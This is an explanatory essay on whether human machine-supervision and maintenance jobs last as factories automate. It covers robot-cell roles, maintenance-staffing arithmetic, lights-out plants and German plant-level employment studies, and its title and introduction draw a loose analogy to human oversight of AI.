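# Do human supervisory and maintenance jobs last as factories automate, and what does that suggest for the oversight of AI?

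## What the jobs are, and what it means for them to last

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves along several axes and does production tasks partly or wholly without human intervention. Inventors built the first ones in the 1950s, and carmakers adopted them over the next two decades. Robots reached electronics, food processing and logistics at any scale only from the 1990s (Baksy, Chandler and Lambert, 2025, *Anatomy of Automation*). They are still concentrated in big factories. Fewer than one in ten British production plants had a robot in 2023, but those plants employed more than a quarter of the sector's workers.

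Robots took over much of the welding, painting and lifting in factories, but people still load, watch, repair and reprogram the machines, and others manage the people who do this work. People have long asked whether these jobs will last as factories automate further. The question now applies to AI too, because many plans for AI assume that skilled people will continue to oversee it. The factory evidence can look contradictory, partly because researchers count different jobs and partly because "last" has several meanings.

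### Who works around a robot

In one welding cell, a robot arm carries a torch, a controller runs the program, a table with clamps holds the steel parts, and a fence surrounds all of it. If anyone opens the gate, the robot stops.

The operator clamps the parts, steps out, starts the cycle and removes the finished piece. The machine supervisor watches the equipment and steps in when it stops or goes wrong. This job was new in 1987, when OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, wrote in its *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* that robotics had "introduced a new type of employee into the industrial workplace". OSHA called this person the corrective maintenance worker, someone normally present whenever the robots run, who adjusts speeds, corrects grips and frees jams. Despite the title, most of that work is machine supervision, not repair.

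The maintenance technician traces and repairs faults in the robot, the controller and the tooling, recalibrates the arm and carries out scheduled inspections. The programmer, often an engineer, decides what the robot does and uses a handheld control called a teach pendant to move the arm from point to point and store each position. The regulator's current manual, OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, limits the arm to 10 inches a second during this work because the programmer may be standing within its reach.

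A line supervisor directs and checks other people's work, deciding who runs which cell, who covers a break, and whose welds need redoing. Machine supervision is a mostly different job despite the similar name, and a plant can lose jobs of one kind while it gains jobs of the other.

The last group is outside contractors, who do necessary work at the plant but are not on its payroll. An integrator designs and installs the cell, specialist firms test its safety functions, and service companies visit to clean and adjust it. OSHA describes an accident in which a service company's worker wiped a dirty sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the arm struck the worker.

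One person often fills two or three of these roles. The corrective maintenance worker of 1987 might also do the programming. The American Welding Society's *Specification for the Qualification of Robotic Arc Welding Personnel* (2005) sorts operators, technicians and maintenance support staff into three levels of qualification. Job titles also don't show how skilled a worker is. According to The Fabricator's *Five traits to look for in a robotic weld cell operator*, an undated trade article, the society required two years of welding experience and a one-year diploma before anyone could take the certified operator test. Elsewhere "operator" may mean someone who feeds parts into a machine all day. Any count of "technicians" or "operators" therefore depends on how the survey or payroll office defined those terms.

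Production managers divide the work more coarsely, into direct and indirect. Direct work is done on the product itself, such as welding, painting or assembling. Indirect work keeps production running and includes maintenance, programming, quality control and material supply. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, the Berlin researcher Jürgens points out that the usual measure of automation covers only direct work. It is the share of production steps in an area that are automated, so a body shop can be more than 90% automated and still have many people working in it.

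In Volkswagen's body shop at Wolfsburg, the share of workers in machine-related jobs rose from 39% in 1978 to 67% in 2015, though the later figure covers only the area that built the Golf. But by Jürgens's count, about a third of the machine-related jobs in 2015 were simple ones such as feeding parts.

### Five meanings of "the job persists"

A hypothetical plant starts with 20 robots and 100 people and, some years later, has 120 robots and 72 people. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

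| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 20 | 120 |
| Operators | 80 | 50 |
| Maintenance workers | 8 | 12 |
| Line supervisors | 4 | 2 |
| Others (programmers, inspectors, material handlers) | 8 | 8 |
| All workers | 100 | 72 |
| Maintenance workers as a share of all workers | 8% | 17% |
| Maintenance workers per robot | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The number of maintenance jobs at the plant rose by half, from 8 to 12, and their share of the workforce doubled. Part of the increase in share came from other people leaving. If the plant had kept its original 8 maintenance workers and hired nobody, their share would still have risen to about 12%, because 30 operators and 2 line supervisors had left. The share of "others" also rose, from 8% to 11%, because the workforce shrank, though they gained no new jobs.

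Counting workers per machine leads to the opposite conclusion. Each maintenance worker used to look after two and a half robots and now looks after ten. That may be harmless if the new robots break down less often, but it may also mean that nobody has time to find out why a robot keeps drifting out of position. The ratio can fall very low. When Ford opened its engine plant in Cleveland in 1951, the line that machined engine blocks was nearly 400 metres long and performed hundreds of operations. Jürgens reports that it needed one supervisor and two maintenance workers.

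Line supervisors fare worse by headcount and by share. Their span of control, the number of people each is responsible for, widens from 20 operators to 25. Whether "supervision" survived in this plant depends on whether the word means supervising people or supervising machines.

The table does not show skill, the fourth meaning. The payroll would look the same whether the 12 maintenance workers diagnosed faults and rewrote programs or followed on-screen instructions to swap a sealed unit and left the diagnosis to the robot's manufacturer.

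The table also omits authority to intervene, which is the right and the practical ability to stop the machine, overrule it or change what it does. On a factory floor, this authority depends partly on how the machines are wired. OSHA's 1987 guidelines called for emergency stops that override every other control, and for a written policy naming the people allowed to work with robots. Only programmers were to have full control of a robot while someone was teaching it. A worker can keep a job beside a robot for years but lose this authority, for instance if the plant lets only the contractor change the program.

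The meaning that matters depends on who is asking. A nineteen-year-old choosing an apprenticeship cares about headcount and skill. Anyone who wants to be sure that a person will notice a dangerous fault and act on it should care more about workers per machine and authority, which employment statistics hardly ever record.

### How automation removes work and adds it

Economists explain changes like those in the invented plant by breaking production into tasks. Making a car door involves cutting, pressing, welding, inspecting, moving and scheduling, and either a person or a machine does each of these. In Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, automation means that machines take over tasks that people used to do. The demand for labour then changes for three reasons, which fit on one line:

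*Change in demand for labour = productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect*

The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task; here it is the 30 operators. The productivity effect works the other way. If robots cut costs or improve quality, the plant can sell more, and extra output needs extra people in the tasks that machines have not taken. The reinstatement effect comes from tasks that did not exist before, or not in that form, and that people do better than machines. (Acemoglu and Restrepo give automation and new tasks an equation each, and new tasks bring a productivity gain of their own.)

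The total may not be positive. Suppose a plant adds 100 units of value and pays 60 of them in wages. Robots then take over enough tasks to cut labour's share from 60% to 50%. If value added grows to 110, the wage bill falls to 55. It returns to 60 only if value added reaches 120. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre machines threaten jobs most. A "so-so" technology, barely cheaper than the workers it replaces, displaces as many people as a brilliant one but adds very little output that would create work for others. Their example is automated customer service.

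Employment also depends on how customers respond to lower prices. *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age* (Deng, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sets out a model in which a plant that installs robots can end up with more workers only if its sales respond more strongly to a lower price than its mix of tasks responds to changes in their costs. Otherwise, total employment must fall. Even when sales respond that strongly, employment can rise or fall, so data are needed to determine the outcome.

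Reinstatement seems to offer hope to the people who look after robots. Deng and colleagues list operating, programming and maintaining robots as the new tasks that robots bring. The corrective maintenance worker of 1987 is an example of reinstatement.

But new tasks can be automated later too, and watching machines is an obvious candidate. In the 1950s, Toyota fitted old machine tools with switches that shut them off automatically if something went wrong, which freed their operators for other work. Deng and colleagues class monitoring and controlling machines as routine manual tasks, along with making and moving goods, and they expect robots to replace this group. By that classification, machine supervision is among the exposed jobs in the factory, while the job of the engineer who decides how the robots should run is among the safest. The displacement effect can therefore reach oversight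 work too, and the claim that robots create oversight jobs is at best true of a particular stage of automation.

### Plant, industry, region

Suppose the plant with the new robots hires 10 more people. Its prices fall, it wins orders from two rivals, and the rivals lay off 15 people in total. A study of the plant would correctly report a gain of 10 jobs, and a study of the industry would correctly report a loss of 5.

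Economists call the rivals' loss "business stealing." Baksy and colleagues list forces that can offset it: cheaper goods can enlarge the market, suppliers can get more orders, and competitors can learn from watching the first adopter. The balance varies. They cite two earlier studies that both found business stealing but reached opposite conclusions about the industry's total employment.

Measuring a whole region adds further complications. Some of the 15 find work at a nearby warehouse and some do not. Spending also shifts between industries that use a lot of labour and industries that use little, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the composition effect. A study of a local labour market combines all of these effects into one number. That number is the right one for a mayor, but it is a poor guide to whether robots and technicians complement each other in production, because it mixes what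 happened inside the plants that bought robots with what happened to everyone else. Deng and colleagues give this as their main reason for studying plants.

Outsourcing makes it harder to tell whether oversight jobs last. When a plant hands its robot maintenance to the manufacturer's service arm, it records fewer technicians, but the same repairs continue and the service firm does the hiring, possibly in another industry and another region. Jürgens warns that outsourcing, relocation and the growing variety of car models all changed employment in car plants at the same time as automation did, and that their effects are very hard to separate over long periods.

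### Event studies, and why growing firms flatter robots

Most plant-level evidence comes from event studies, which compare plants that adopted robots with similar plants that did not. The researcher measures how employment at each adopter changed from before the year it first used a robot to after it, then subtracts the change at the similar plants over the same years. If employment grew by 10% at the adopters and 4% at the others, the estimated effect of adoption is 6 percentage points.

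A plant that adopted robots two years earlier is a poor comparison for a new adopter because it may still be adjusting to its own robots, and including such plants can turn a positive estimate negative. Deng and colleagues compared 116 German factories that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with factories that never did. Since the never-adopters had no adoption year to count from, the researchers split them at random into four groups and assigned each group one of the four adoption years.

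The subtraction depends on two assumptions. The first is that adopters and non-adopters would have followed parallel paths without robots. The second is that adopters did not start hiring or firing early because they knew the robots were coming. Researchers check both by looking at the years before adoption, when the gap between the groups should stay flat. A flat gap supports the assumptions but doesn't prove them, because something else may have happened in the year of adoption.

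Growth is the most likely other explanation for why firms that buy robots also add jobs. A robot has a large fixed cost, so only a firm with enough output to spread it over will buy one. British plants with robots had 234 workers on average, against 76 for all plants. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (2020) found that French firms that imported robots were larger and more productive than others in their industry, and tended to import them after a period of expansion. If a firm wins a big contract, then buys robots and hires people, the robots can seem in the data to have created the jobs. The later journal version, by Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, tried to separate the effect of growth from the effect of robots. It found that surges in demand made robot imports and jobs rise together, whereas exposure to automation that was unrelated to the firm's own fortunes led to job losses.

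Baksy and colleagues reran their analysis, comparing adopters only with plants that would adopt robots later, because they reasoned that future adopters resemble present ones more than never-adopters do. They also argue that a robot takes so long to plan, approve and install that a sudden jump in orders cannot explain both the robot and the hiring. These remedies only partly solve the problem, because a firm that plans a robot two years ahead often expects to be bigger by then, and future adopters may be waiting for their own expansion. Baksy and colleagues do not claim a strictly causal reading, and Deng and colleagues say their estimate for total employment may be too high.

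Event studies of this kind have another limit, which matters more for oversight jobs than for jobs in general. They treat only the adoption of the first robot as an event, so the invented plant's growth from 20 robots to 120 would not count. The follow-up, one year after adoption in the German study and four in the British one, is also too short to show whether the technicians hired for the first robots are still needed once there are a hundred.

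The method is more reliable for the mix of jobs inside a plant. Deng and colleagues argue that a surge in demand should make a plant hire more workers of every kind in the same proportions, so a shift toward technicians after a plant adopts robots probably reflects the robots. The claim about proportions follows from how they model production and is plausible as a first approximation, but it could be wrong. A plant that wins a big order may well need extra planners and engineers before it needs extra welders, whether or not it has robots.

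## How much human maintenance an automated factory needs

The hypothetical plant went from 20 robots to 120 and from 8 maintenance workers to 12. A real plant could have ended up with 6 workers or 40, depending on how often its robots broke down and how long each repair took. Simple arithmetic shows how many workers a plant needs, and which improvements would put technicians out of work rather than only move them to another employer.

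### Counting the hours

A robot breaks down λ times a year, and each breakdown takes r hours of a technician's labour. The robot also needs p hours a year of planned work, such as greasing its joints and changing cables before they wear through. One robot therefore takes up λr + p hours a year, and M robots take up M times as many. If a technician has h working hours a year, the plant needs N technicians:

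*N = M(λr + p) / h*

Suppose a plant has 500 robots. Each breaks down 12 times a year, each breakdown takes 3 hours to fix, and planned maintenance takes another 24 hours per robot per year. That makes 60 hours per robot and 30,000 hours in all, so the plant needs 20 technicians who each work 1,500 hours a year. The table adds some possible futures for this plant, also using invented figures.

| | Robots | Breakdowns per robot | Hours per robot | Technicians | Robots per technician |
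|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 12 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| Triple the fleet, half the breakdowns | 1,500 | 6 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| The same, with half the planned work | 1,500 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Triple the fleet, no breakdowns at all | 1,500 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 63 |

In every scenario, the plant employs more technicians, although each one looks after more robots than before. Even if the robots never broke down, planned work would keep 24 technicians busy. With three times as many robots, the plant could manage with its original 20 technicians only if it cut the work on each robot from 60 hours to 20. Halving the breakdowns would cut the hours per robot by only 30%, and a 43% increase in the number of robots would offset that reduction.

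The formula gives a minimum, since it assumes that maintenance work arrives evenly and that a technician is always available to do it. A plant that runs day and night all year operates for 8,760 hours, and keeping one technician on site throughout takes almost six people. A plant with 20 of these robots has only 1,200 hours of maintenance a year, less than one person's work, but it needs six people if a technician must always be there. Small plants can rarely justify that, so they call in a contractor or leave a stopped robot idle until morning.

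Large plants have a different problem, which is that several robots can break down at once. The 500 robots break down 6,000 times a year, which keeps about two technicians busy on average. Suppose three technicians are on duty for breakdowns, each repair needs one of them, and faults occur at random. Erlang's standard queueing formula then gives a 47% chance that a stopped robot will have to wait for a technician. A fourth technician reduces that to 19%. Filling four posts around the clock takes about 23 people and the planned work takes another 8, so this level of cover requires 31 technicians rather than the minimum of 20. How many extra technicians a plant hires depends on what an hour of lost production costs it.

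### Three people in Cleveland, fifty in a car plant

Real figures for technicians per machine are scarce, and two that look useful turn out to be weak.

The leaner one is the three-person crew of Ford's 1951 engine-block line in Cleveland. Jürgens describes the line as dozens of transfer machines, which are machine tools joined together so that each block moves automatically from one to the next. Two of the three workers did maintenance, replacing worn tools and making repairs, but they were the crew of a single line. Robins (1955), in *Automation*, an article in a Trotskyist magazine, cites the trade journal *Mill and Factory* for a workforce of 500 at the Cleveland plant. The trades he lists suggest that these people serviced the plant: about 100 cleaners and sweepers, about 50 carpenters and millwrights, and lubrication and hydraulic specialists, toolmakers, pipefitters, electricians and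 electronic technicians. Robins wanted to prove that maintenance would not absorb the workers whom automation displaced, so he had no motive to exaggerate the size of the maintenance workforce. Excluding the cleaners leaves about 400 people, so using the line's two maintenance workers as an estimate for the whole plant would be too low by a factor of about 200.

Other engine-block lines of the period had more workers too. Time's *AUTOMATION* reported that Walter Reuther, president of the CIO union federation, told a congressional committee in 1955 about an automatic line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. The gap between 3 and 41 may come partly from who was counted, since 3 looks like one shift's crew, while 41 could include every shift, along with inspectors and tool setters. The Cleveland plant as a whole still employed about 4,500 people in the 1970s and made up to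 4,000 engines a day, according to AP's *Ford revs up idled engine factory*.

The more generous figure, 50 technicians for 500 robots, comes from Gorle and Clive's *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (2011), a report by the London consultancy Metra Martech. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, commissioned the work in 2009 and an update in 2012 (Robohub, *Do industrial robots really have a positive impact on employment?*, 2013). Gorle and Clive write that a car plant with 500 robots "could require say 50 skilled technicians", but they cite no plant or survey to support this assumption.

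Gorle and Clive then estimated the total number of jobs. Carmakers had 365,000 robots, which at one technician for every ten robots gave about 36,000 jobs. Other industries had 656,000 robots, typically in smaller installations, so they assumed about twice as many technicians there, one for every five or six robots. Together this gave between 145,000 and 167,000 jobs, and they settled on 150,000. They added another 150,000 for people who build robot systems. The federation had paid for the report, and a selection of its members agreed that the total of 300,000 was of the right order of magnitude. The report is also unclear about who the first 150,000 are. The detailed calculation describes them as in-house technicians and systems integrators, but the summary calls them "support staff and operators".

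The estimate later appeared in academic work. In *Robots and humans as co-workers?*, Moniz (2013) quotes the figure of 50 technicians in a footnote and repeats the figure of 36,000 jobs. In the main text, he also puts the number of workers "dealing directly with robots" at around 4 million, about three per robot, and refers the reader to Gorle and Clive. Their ratio of two to three jobs per robot, however, covers all the manufacturing jobs that they think would not exist without robots. The same source can therefore appear to support either a tenth of a worker per robot or three workers. Frank Tobe, the robotics journalist who wrote the Robohub article, criticised the report's wider totals because it could not measure how many workers robots had displaced. He still thought the report was a valuable tool for showing that the industry creates jobs.

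Running the formula backwards can still test whether a weak number is plausible. Fifty technicians working 1,500 hours each have 150 hours a year for every robot, or about three hours a week. If planned work takes 24 hours a year and each repair takes 3, a robot would have to break down 42 times a year, nearly once a week, to use up the remaining time. That seems like a lot for a robot arm alone, but less so for a whole welding cell with its clamps, torch, cables, sensors and part feeders, all of which the same technicians probably maintain. The higher ratio outside car plants also makes sense, because a small installation needs somebody on call however few robots it has.

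Records from Volkswagen's body shop in Wolfsburg offer a rough check. Among the 2015 workers in the area that built the Golf, skilled jobs such as maintenance made up 30% of the machine-related jobs, by Jürgens's count, and therefore about a fifth of all jobs there. We can't calculate technicians per robot without the number of robots, but a shop that automated needed far more than a small repair crew. The range of possible ratios is wide, and the evidence fits one technician for every ten robots in a car plant better than it fits Cleveland's crew of two.

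### What could shrink the work

Better robots break down less often, which lowers λ. Moniz reports that the average time between failures has "dramatically improved" but gives no figures. Plants that automate in order to run at night lose some of this benefit, because robots that run for more hours break down more times a year. A robot that fails every 500 running hours breaks down 12 times a year if it runs for 6,000 hours, and 17 or 18 times if it runs around the clock.

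Swappable parts lower r. If a technician can replace a failed motor as a sealed unit in one hour rather than repair it in three, the plant with 500 robots needs 12 technicians instead of 20. Some of the saved work moves to the workshop that repairs the old motor, unless it is cheaper to throw the motor away.

Sensors that predict failures turn breakdowns into planned work. Suppose they catch half of the 12 breakdowns in time, and each one caught takes one hour of planned work. Each robot then needs 48 hours of work a year, and the plant needs 16 technicians. False alarms would reduce the saving, because someone has to check each one.

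Factories have been slow to get this far. In the trade overview *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, Singh (2026) describes interviews in which maintenance practitioners said that most efforts were pilots or narrow uses, such as spotting unusual readings, and that large deployments were rare. Many digital twins, computer models of a machine fed with live data, only display data on a dashboard and cannot act on the equipment. Singh points out that such a system needs "somebody awake in the building" to read it. If nobody reads its warnings overnight, it does not prevent stoppages or reduce the need for technicians.

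Remote diagnosis allows part of a repair to be done from outside the factory. An engineer who can see a robot's error log from another city may find the fault before anyone opens the cell, and can do the same for a hundred other plants. This saves the most labor where plants need more technicians to keep a minimum crew on site than to do the maintenance itself. Ten small plants with 20 robots each would need nearly 60 technicians in total to keep one on site at each plant at all times. Their maintenance takes only 12,000 hours a year, which is enough work for eight people, not counting travel time.

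AI assistants may cut the time technicians spend on tasks other than maintenance, which the formula doesn't show. A technician paid for 1,500 hours spends some of them looking for manuals, ordering parts and filling in forms. If those tasks take 500 hours, h falls to 1,000 and the plant that needed 20 technicians needs 30. Software that does the paperwork could bring the number back down. *Slashing 'Wrench Time'* (Bendigeri, 2026) describes AI that would also coordinate repairs and robots that would carry out some of them. It is a trade article about what the technology could do, and measured results from working factories would be better evidence. If robots repaired robots at scale, λr and p would both fall sharply, and the number of technicians could fall sharply even as the fleet grew.

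M can also fall as automation advances. In 2010 Volkswagen commissioned an 80-metre-long press that can stamp large body parts whole. Before such presses, the body shop had to weld these parts together from many smaller pieces, and by then robots were doing the welding. Jürgens writes that the new press made robots redundant rather than people. He does not discuss the effect on the maintenance crew, but technicians don't have to service robots that the plant no longer needs.

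Contracts change who employs the technicians. Under "robot as a service", the factory pays a monthly or usage fee instead of buying the robot. Smart Industry's *Adoption of automation, AI-powered tools accelerating across sectors, survey shows* reports a survey by RobCo, which offers robots on these terms, in which the most automated companies were the most open to them. RobCo suggested that these companies would "rather buy outcomes than equipment", but it has an obvious interest in that answer. If the fee covers repairs, technicians' jobs can move to the supplier, which then has a stronger reason to make robots that seldom fail and are quick to fix because it pays for the technicians' time, and this can later remove some of those jobs.

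The work left on site is mostly manual. People free jammed parts, change worn tools, pull new cables through robot arms, and work out why a clamp that was fine on Monday now holds the steel a millimetre too far to the left. These jobs are hard for robots because they vary from one fault to the next and often involve reaching into awkward places. But the list of jobs that need people is getting shorter. Cleaners were about a fifth of the 500 people at Cleveland, and at one Chinese ore-processing plant robots now do the sweeping and the inspection rounds.

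### Factories with the lights off

A lights-out factory is a plant, or part of one, designed to run for long periods with nobody on the floor. The formula suggests that N stays above zero even there, because the robots need as many hours of maintenance as they would in a staffed plant. A plant that sends everyone home at night needs fewer people for cover, but its repairs wait until morning. Keeping one technician on site only on weekdays, for about 2,000 hours a year, takes one or two people instead of six.

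How long a plant can run unattended depends on how many machines have to work at once. A single machine that breaks down 12 times a year has a 99% chance of getting through an eight-hour night without a breakdown. A line of 20 such machines, where one failure stops them all, has an 80% chance, so it would stop about one night in five. Over 30 days, the single machine has a 37% chance of running without a breakdown, and the line has practically none. For the line to have a 90% chance of running that long, each machine could break down only once in about 16 years. A plant that does run for weeks must have unusually reliable machines, spare machines, or separate cells that can fail without stopping the rest.

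FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, is the classic example of an automated factory. Since about 2001 its robots have built other robots at its site near Mount Fuji, and the usual account is that they can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. That figure is a maximum, and it doesn't show how often the plant runs that long or how many people come in afterward. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it describes as running around the clock with the lights off and able to make about ten million phones a year. Both companies promote the idea of automated factories along with their products, so their figures are best read as what the plants can do under good conditions.

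Phones suit this kind of automation because a factory makes millions of nearly identical ones. Singh finds the convincing cases in this sort of high-volume, low-variety work. A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run overnight by itself if it has robot loaders, automatic measuring and sensors that track tool wear. A change in the mix of products, or one fixture that drifts out of position, can stop it from running unattended. The equipment is also expensive, because the cell needs spare sensors, automatic inspection and a way to clear metal chips and coolant. Workshops with short runs rarely earn that money back, unlike firms with long, predictable ones.

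*探访“黑灯工厂”* ("A visit to the 'dark factories'"; Wu and Hong, 2026) is a more recent report from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Wu and Hong visited a Shenyang Machine Tool plant in Shenyang, north-eastern China, at ten at night and saw almost nobody. Driverless carts brought metal parts to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms picked them up and clamped them in place. The company has converted three workshops this way, and they can run 24 hours a day.

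A section head told Wu and Hong that one person used to run one or two machines at most, loading them by hand, and that production efficiency has since risen by 50%. If he meant output per worker, the workshop still needs two-thirds as many people as before for the same output. They may work in the daytime, or in planning, programming and repair. The plant also has an AI system that raises the alarm when it detects open flames or someone smoking, which suggests that people are still present.

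The ore-processing plant with the sweeping robots belongs to a subsidiary of the steelmaker Ansteel. Its staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. People still supervise the machines, but a supervisor who sees that something is wrong can no longer walk over and look at it. Wu and Hong do not report how many people work in the control centre or how many go out to make repairs. By their figures, China has graded more than 56,000 factories as "smart" at the basic level and 15 at the top level, but a smart factory can still have staff, so these counts do not measure lights-out production.

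Production lines without production workers also predate the phrase "lights-out". Robins collected examples from the trade press of 1953 and 1954. Packard's new engine plant in Michigan had automatic lines with one operator at the control panel, and Buick had removed every production worker from the machining of engine blocks and cylinder heads, but Chevrolet kept a worker beside each of about 18 machines to change the tools. In the seventy years since, factories have often run a line, or a whole night, without production workers. The documented cases do not include a whole factory that also runs without human maintenance.

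### Plants that took the machines out again

Some companies automated more than they could keep running, then returned some of the work to people. Tesla is the most public example. In early 2018 it was far behind its target of 5,000 Model 3 cars a week at its plant in Fremont, California. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told CBS that a complex network of conveyors had not worked and that Tesla had removed it. That April he wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". He told investors on a call that a robot meant to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs could not reliably pick them up, which human hands do easily. Tesla put up another assembly line in a tent, relied more on manual work, and reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June.

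Volkswagen had a similar experience after it set out in the early 1980s to automate a quarter of the assembly of the Golf and Jetta in Hall 54 at Wolfsburg. Jürgens reports that malfunctions were frequent, that the complicated layout made them worse, and that the automation was too rigid for the growing variety of models. Volkswagen had to carry out a major rebuild within a few years and gave up the concept in 1997. The replacement used more robots, but on parallel lines that could each build every version of the car. It cut no jobs and automated about a third of assembly, hardly more than before. Toyota tried a comprehensive automation programme at its Tahara plant, judged it a failure and dismantled it. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Changes in Occupational Structures in the Automobile Industry*, Krzywdzinski (2020) calls the outcome of General Motors' attempt at high-tech automation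 in the 1980s a "fiasco".

In the formula, λ was too high in these cases. A machine that fails every hour on a soft or awkward part would need a technician beside it, and it is then cheaper to have a person do the job. So the retreats protected assemblers more than technicians. They are also weak evidence about the future, because they show what the robots of 1985 or 2018 could not do. Those robots struggled largely with grip, vision and variety, and robots can improve at these.

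Carmakers can also avoid the problem by changing the car. Tesla now casts large sections of the underbody in one piece instead of joining many parts, and it offers few variants of each model. Jürgens cites a report that puts labour at about 10 hours per car, and a projection goes as low as one hour. He is sceptical of such promises after the earlier failures, and notes that the casting replaces welding that robots already did, at Tesla and elsewhere. A simpler car may need fewer people to assemble it, and it also leaves technicians fewer robots to maintain.

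## Technicians and engineers in plants that adopt robots

Arithmetic can show how many technicians a plant would need, but not whether plants that buy robots hire them. Researchers have studied this using payroll records, job adverts and tax data from Germany, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Denmark. In all five countries, employment grew at the plants or firms that adopted robots, and in several countries technical staff did better than production-line workers. But none of the researchers set out to count maintenance workers, so what the results show about them depends largely on which statistical group they fall into.

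### Who the German plants hired

The most detailed evidence comes from a German study that Deng and colleagues published in the *European Economic Review* in November 2024. They added questions about robots to a national survey of workplaces in 2019 and asked each plant how many it had used in every year since 2014. They linked the answers to social security records, which include workers' occupations, so the job counts do not rely on a manager's memory. They compared 116 plants that adopted robots with 1,962 that had none.

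The table compares the year after adoption with the third year before adoption. The last column applies the results to a plant with an average mix of jobs and 223 workers, the average for adopters. The ranges and headcounts are calculated from the published estimates and their standard errors.

| | Share of workers before adoption | Change relative to non-adopters | 95% range | Extra workers in a plant of 223 |
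|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manual | 34% | +2% | −9% to +14% | 1 |
| Qualified manual | 29% | +6% | −5% to +19% | 4 |
| Technicians and engineers | 12% | +8% | 0% to +17% | 2 |
| All workers | 100% | +5% | 0% to +11% | 12 |

Managers, service workers and office staff account for the other extra jobs. Each row is a separate estimate, so the rows may not add up exactly.

Technicians and engineers had the largest percentage gain of the three groups, and the only statistically significant one. The gain is about two people per plant, which is more than maintenance alone would explain. At the illustrative 60 hours of maintenance per robot per year, two technicians could maintain 50 robots, and few plants are likely to start with that many. Some of the new employees probably plan, program and set up the robots, or do other work in a growing plant. Plants need much of the setup only once, so some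 of these jobs may end once the robots are installed.

Technicians and engineers also became more common in plants without robots. Over the same four years, their numbers there rose by about 5%, while total employment grew by about 1%. The 8% is in addition to this general rise.

The estimated effect on simple manual jobs is close to zero, but it is so imprecise that it is consistent with anything from a 9% loss to a 14% gain. In the year the robots arrived, hiring for these jobs rose by about 24% relative to non-adopters, and departures rose by about 18%. Plants seem to have replaced some of the people in these jobs without cutting the number of jobs. Hiring of technicians and engineers also rose, but their departures did not.

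Deng and colleagues interpret their results as showing that robots shift a plant's workforce toward technicians, but the evidence for this is weak. The gain for technicians and engineers is about 6 percentage points larger than the gain for simple manual workers, but the margins of error are about 8 points on one estimate and 11 on the other. Unless the errors in the two estimates are very highly correlated, a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The plants that adopted robots were also much bigger than those in the comparison group, which had 86 workers on average, and big plants may have been changing their mix of jobs for other reasons.

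The choice of scale matters too. Economists usually measure this sort of growth with logarithms, but zero has no logarithm, and some plants have no technicians at all. For a plant with *z* workers in a group, Deng and colleagues used a similar function:

*ln(z + √(z² + 1))*

It equals zero when *z* is zero and behaves like a logarithm when *z* is large. A plant that hires its first technician moves up by 0.88 on this scale, while one that goes from 20 to 21 moves up by 0.05, so a few plants with hardly any technicians can strongly influence the result. When the researchers switched to ordinary logarithms, about a quarter of the observations dropped out, and the gain for technicians and engineers fell to 7% and was no longer statistically significant. This is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the finding, since the estimate barely changed and a smaller sample is bound to be noisier.

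### Where the statistics put a maintenance fitter

In German factories, the people who repair robots have often trained as fitters or electricians. The study's occupational scheme groups these trades with skilled production workers, not technicians.

The sociologist Hans-Peter Blossfeld developed the scheme from the 1970 census. According to *Blossfeld's Occupational Classification*, from Germany's federal institute for vocational training (BIBB), a manual occupation is skilled, or "qualified", if no more than 40% of its workers were unskilled, and simple if about 60% or more were. *Zur Aktualisierung der Berufsklassifikation von Blossfeld mit der Klassifikation der Berufe 2010* (Schimpl-Neimanns 2020), a study of how to update the scheme, gives examples of each group. Qualified manual workers include fitters, electricians, precision mechanics, bookbinders, brewers and carpenters. The technicians'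 group includes mechanical and electrical technicians and people who survey land. Welders, whose work robots took over early, are among the simple manual workers. The list does not name maintenance fitters separately, but they presumably belong with the other fitters.

So the 8% gain is probably mostly among people who design, plan, test and program. The table's qualified manual row matters most for maintenance, and its 6% figure is uncertain.

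That estimate does not rule out a gain in qualified manual workers. Deng and colleagues ran three checks on it. The gain was almost 10% both when they left out plants with fewer than 20 workers and when they used ordinary logarithms, and both results are significant at the looser 10% level. In the third check, which ranked plants by the size of each group, the gain was again too small to distinguish from chance. On balance, the evidence that adopters took on more qualified manual workers is not much weaker than the evidence that they took on more technicians and engineers.

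The timing is less clear, because qualified manual jobs were already up by about 5% in the year before the robots arrived. Plants may have hired fitters in preparation, or they may have been expanding anyway. Qualified manual work is also a broad category, so the number of maintenance fitters could have grown while other skilled trades shrank, or the reverse.

Coding errors also put some workers in the wrong occupational group. Germany introduced a new set of occupational codes in 2010, and only 59% of the old detailed classes have a unique match in the new ones. Schimpl-Neimanns tried to rebuild Blossfeld's groups from the new codes in a public survey file, which gives occupations only in coarse categories. His first attempt misclassified 15% of all workers and 35% of simple manual workers. Deng and colleagues also had to convert codes for part of their analysis. They probably made fewer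 mistakes because their records were more detailed, but any confusion between skilled and simple manual jobs would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Deng and colleagues count monitoring machines, but not repairing them, among the routine tasks that robots can replace. Using a large survey of workers, they estimated that such tasks make up 28% of the work in simple manual jobs, 22% in qualified manual jobs and 11% in technician and engineer jobs. By their classification, a fitter who spends half the day monitoring a line and half repairing it has a job that is half replaceable.

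This choice does not affect the headcounts, which come from payroll records, but it affects what people can conclude from them. An increase in technicians does not show that a plant needs more people to watch machines, because the study assumes that robots can do the watching.

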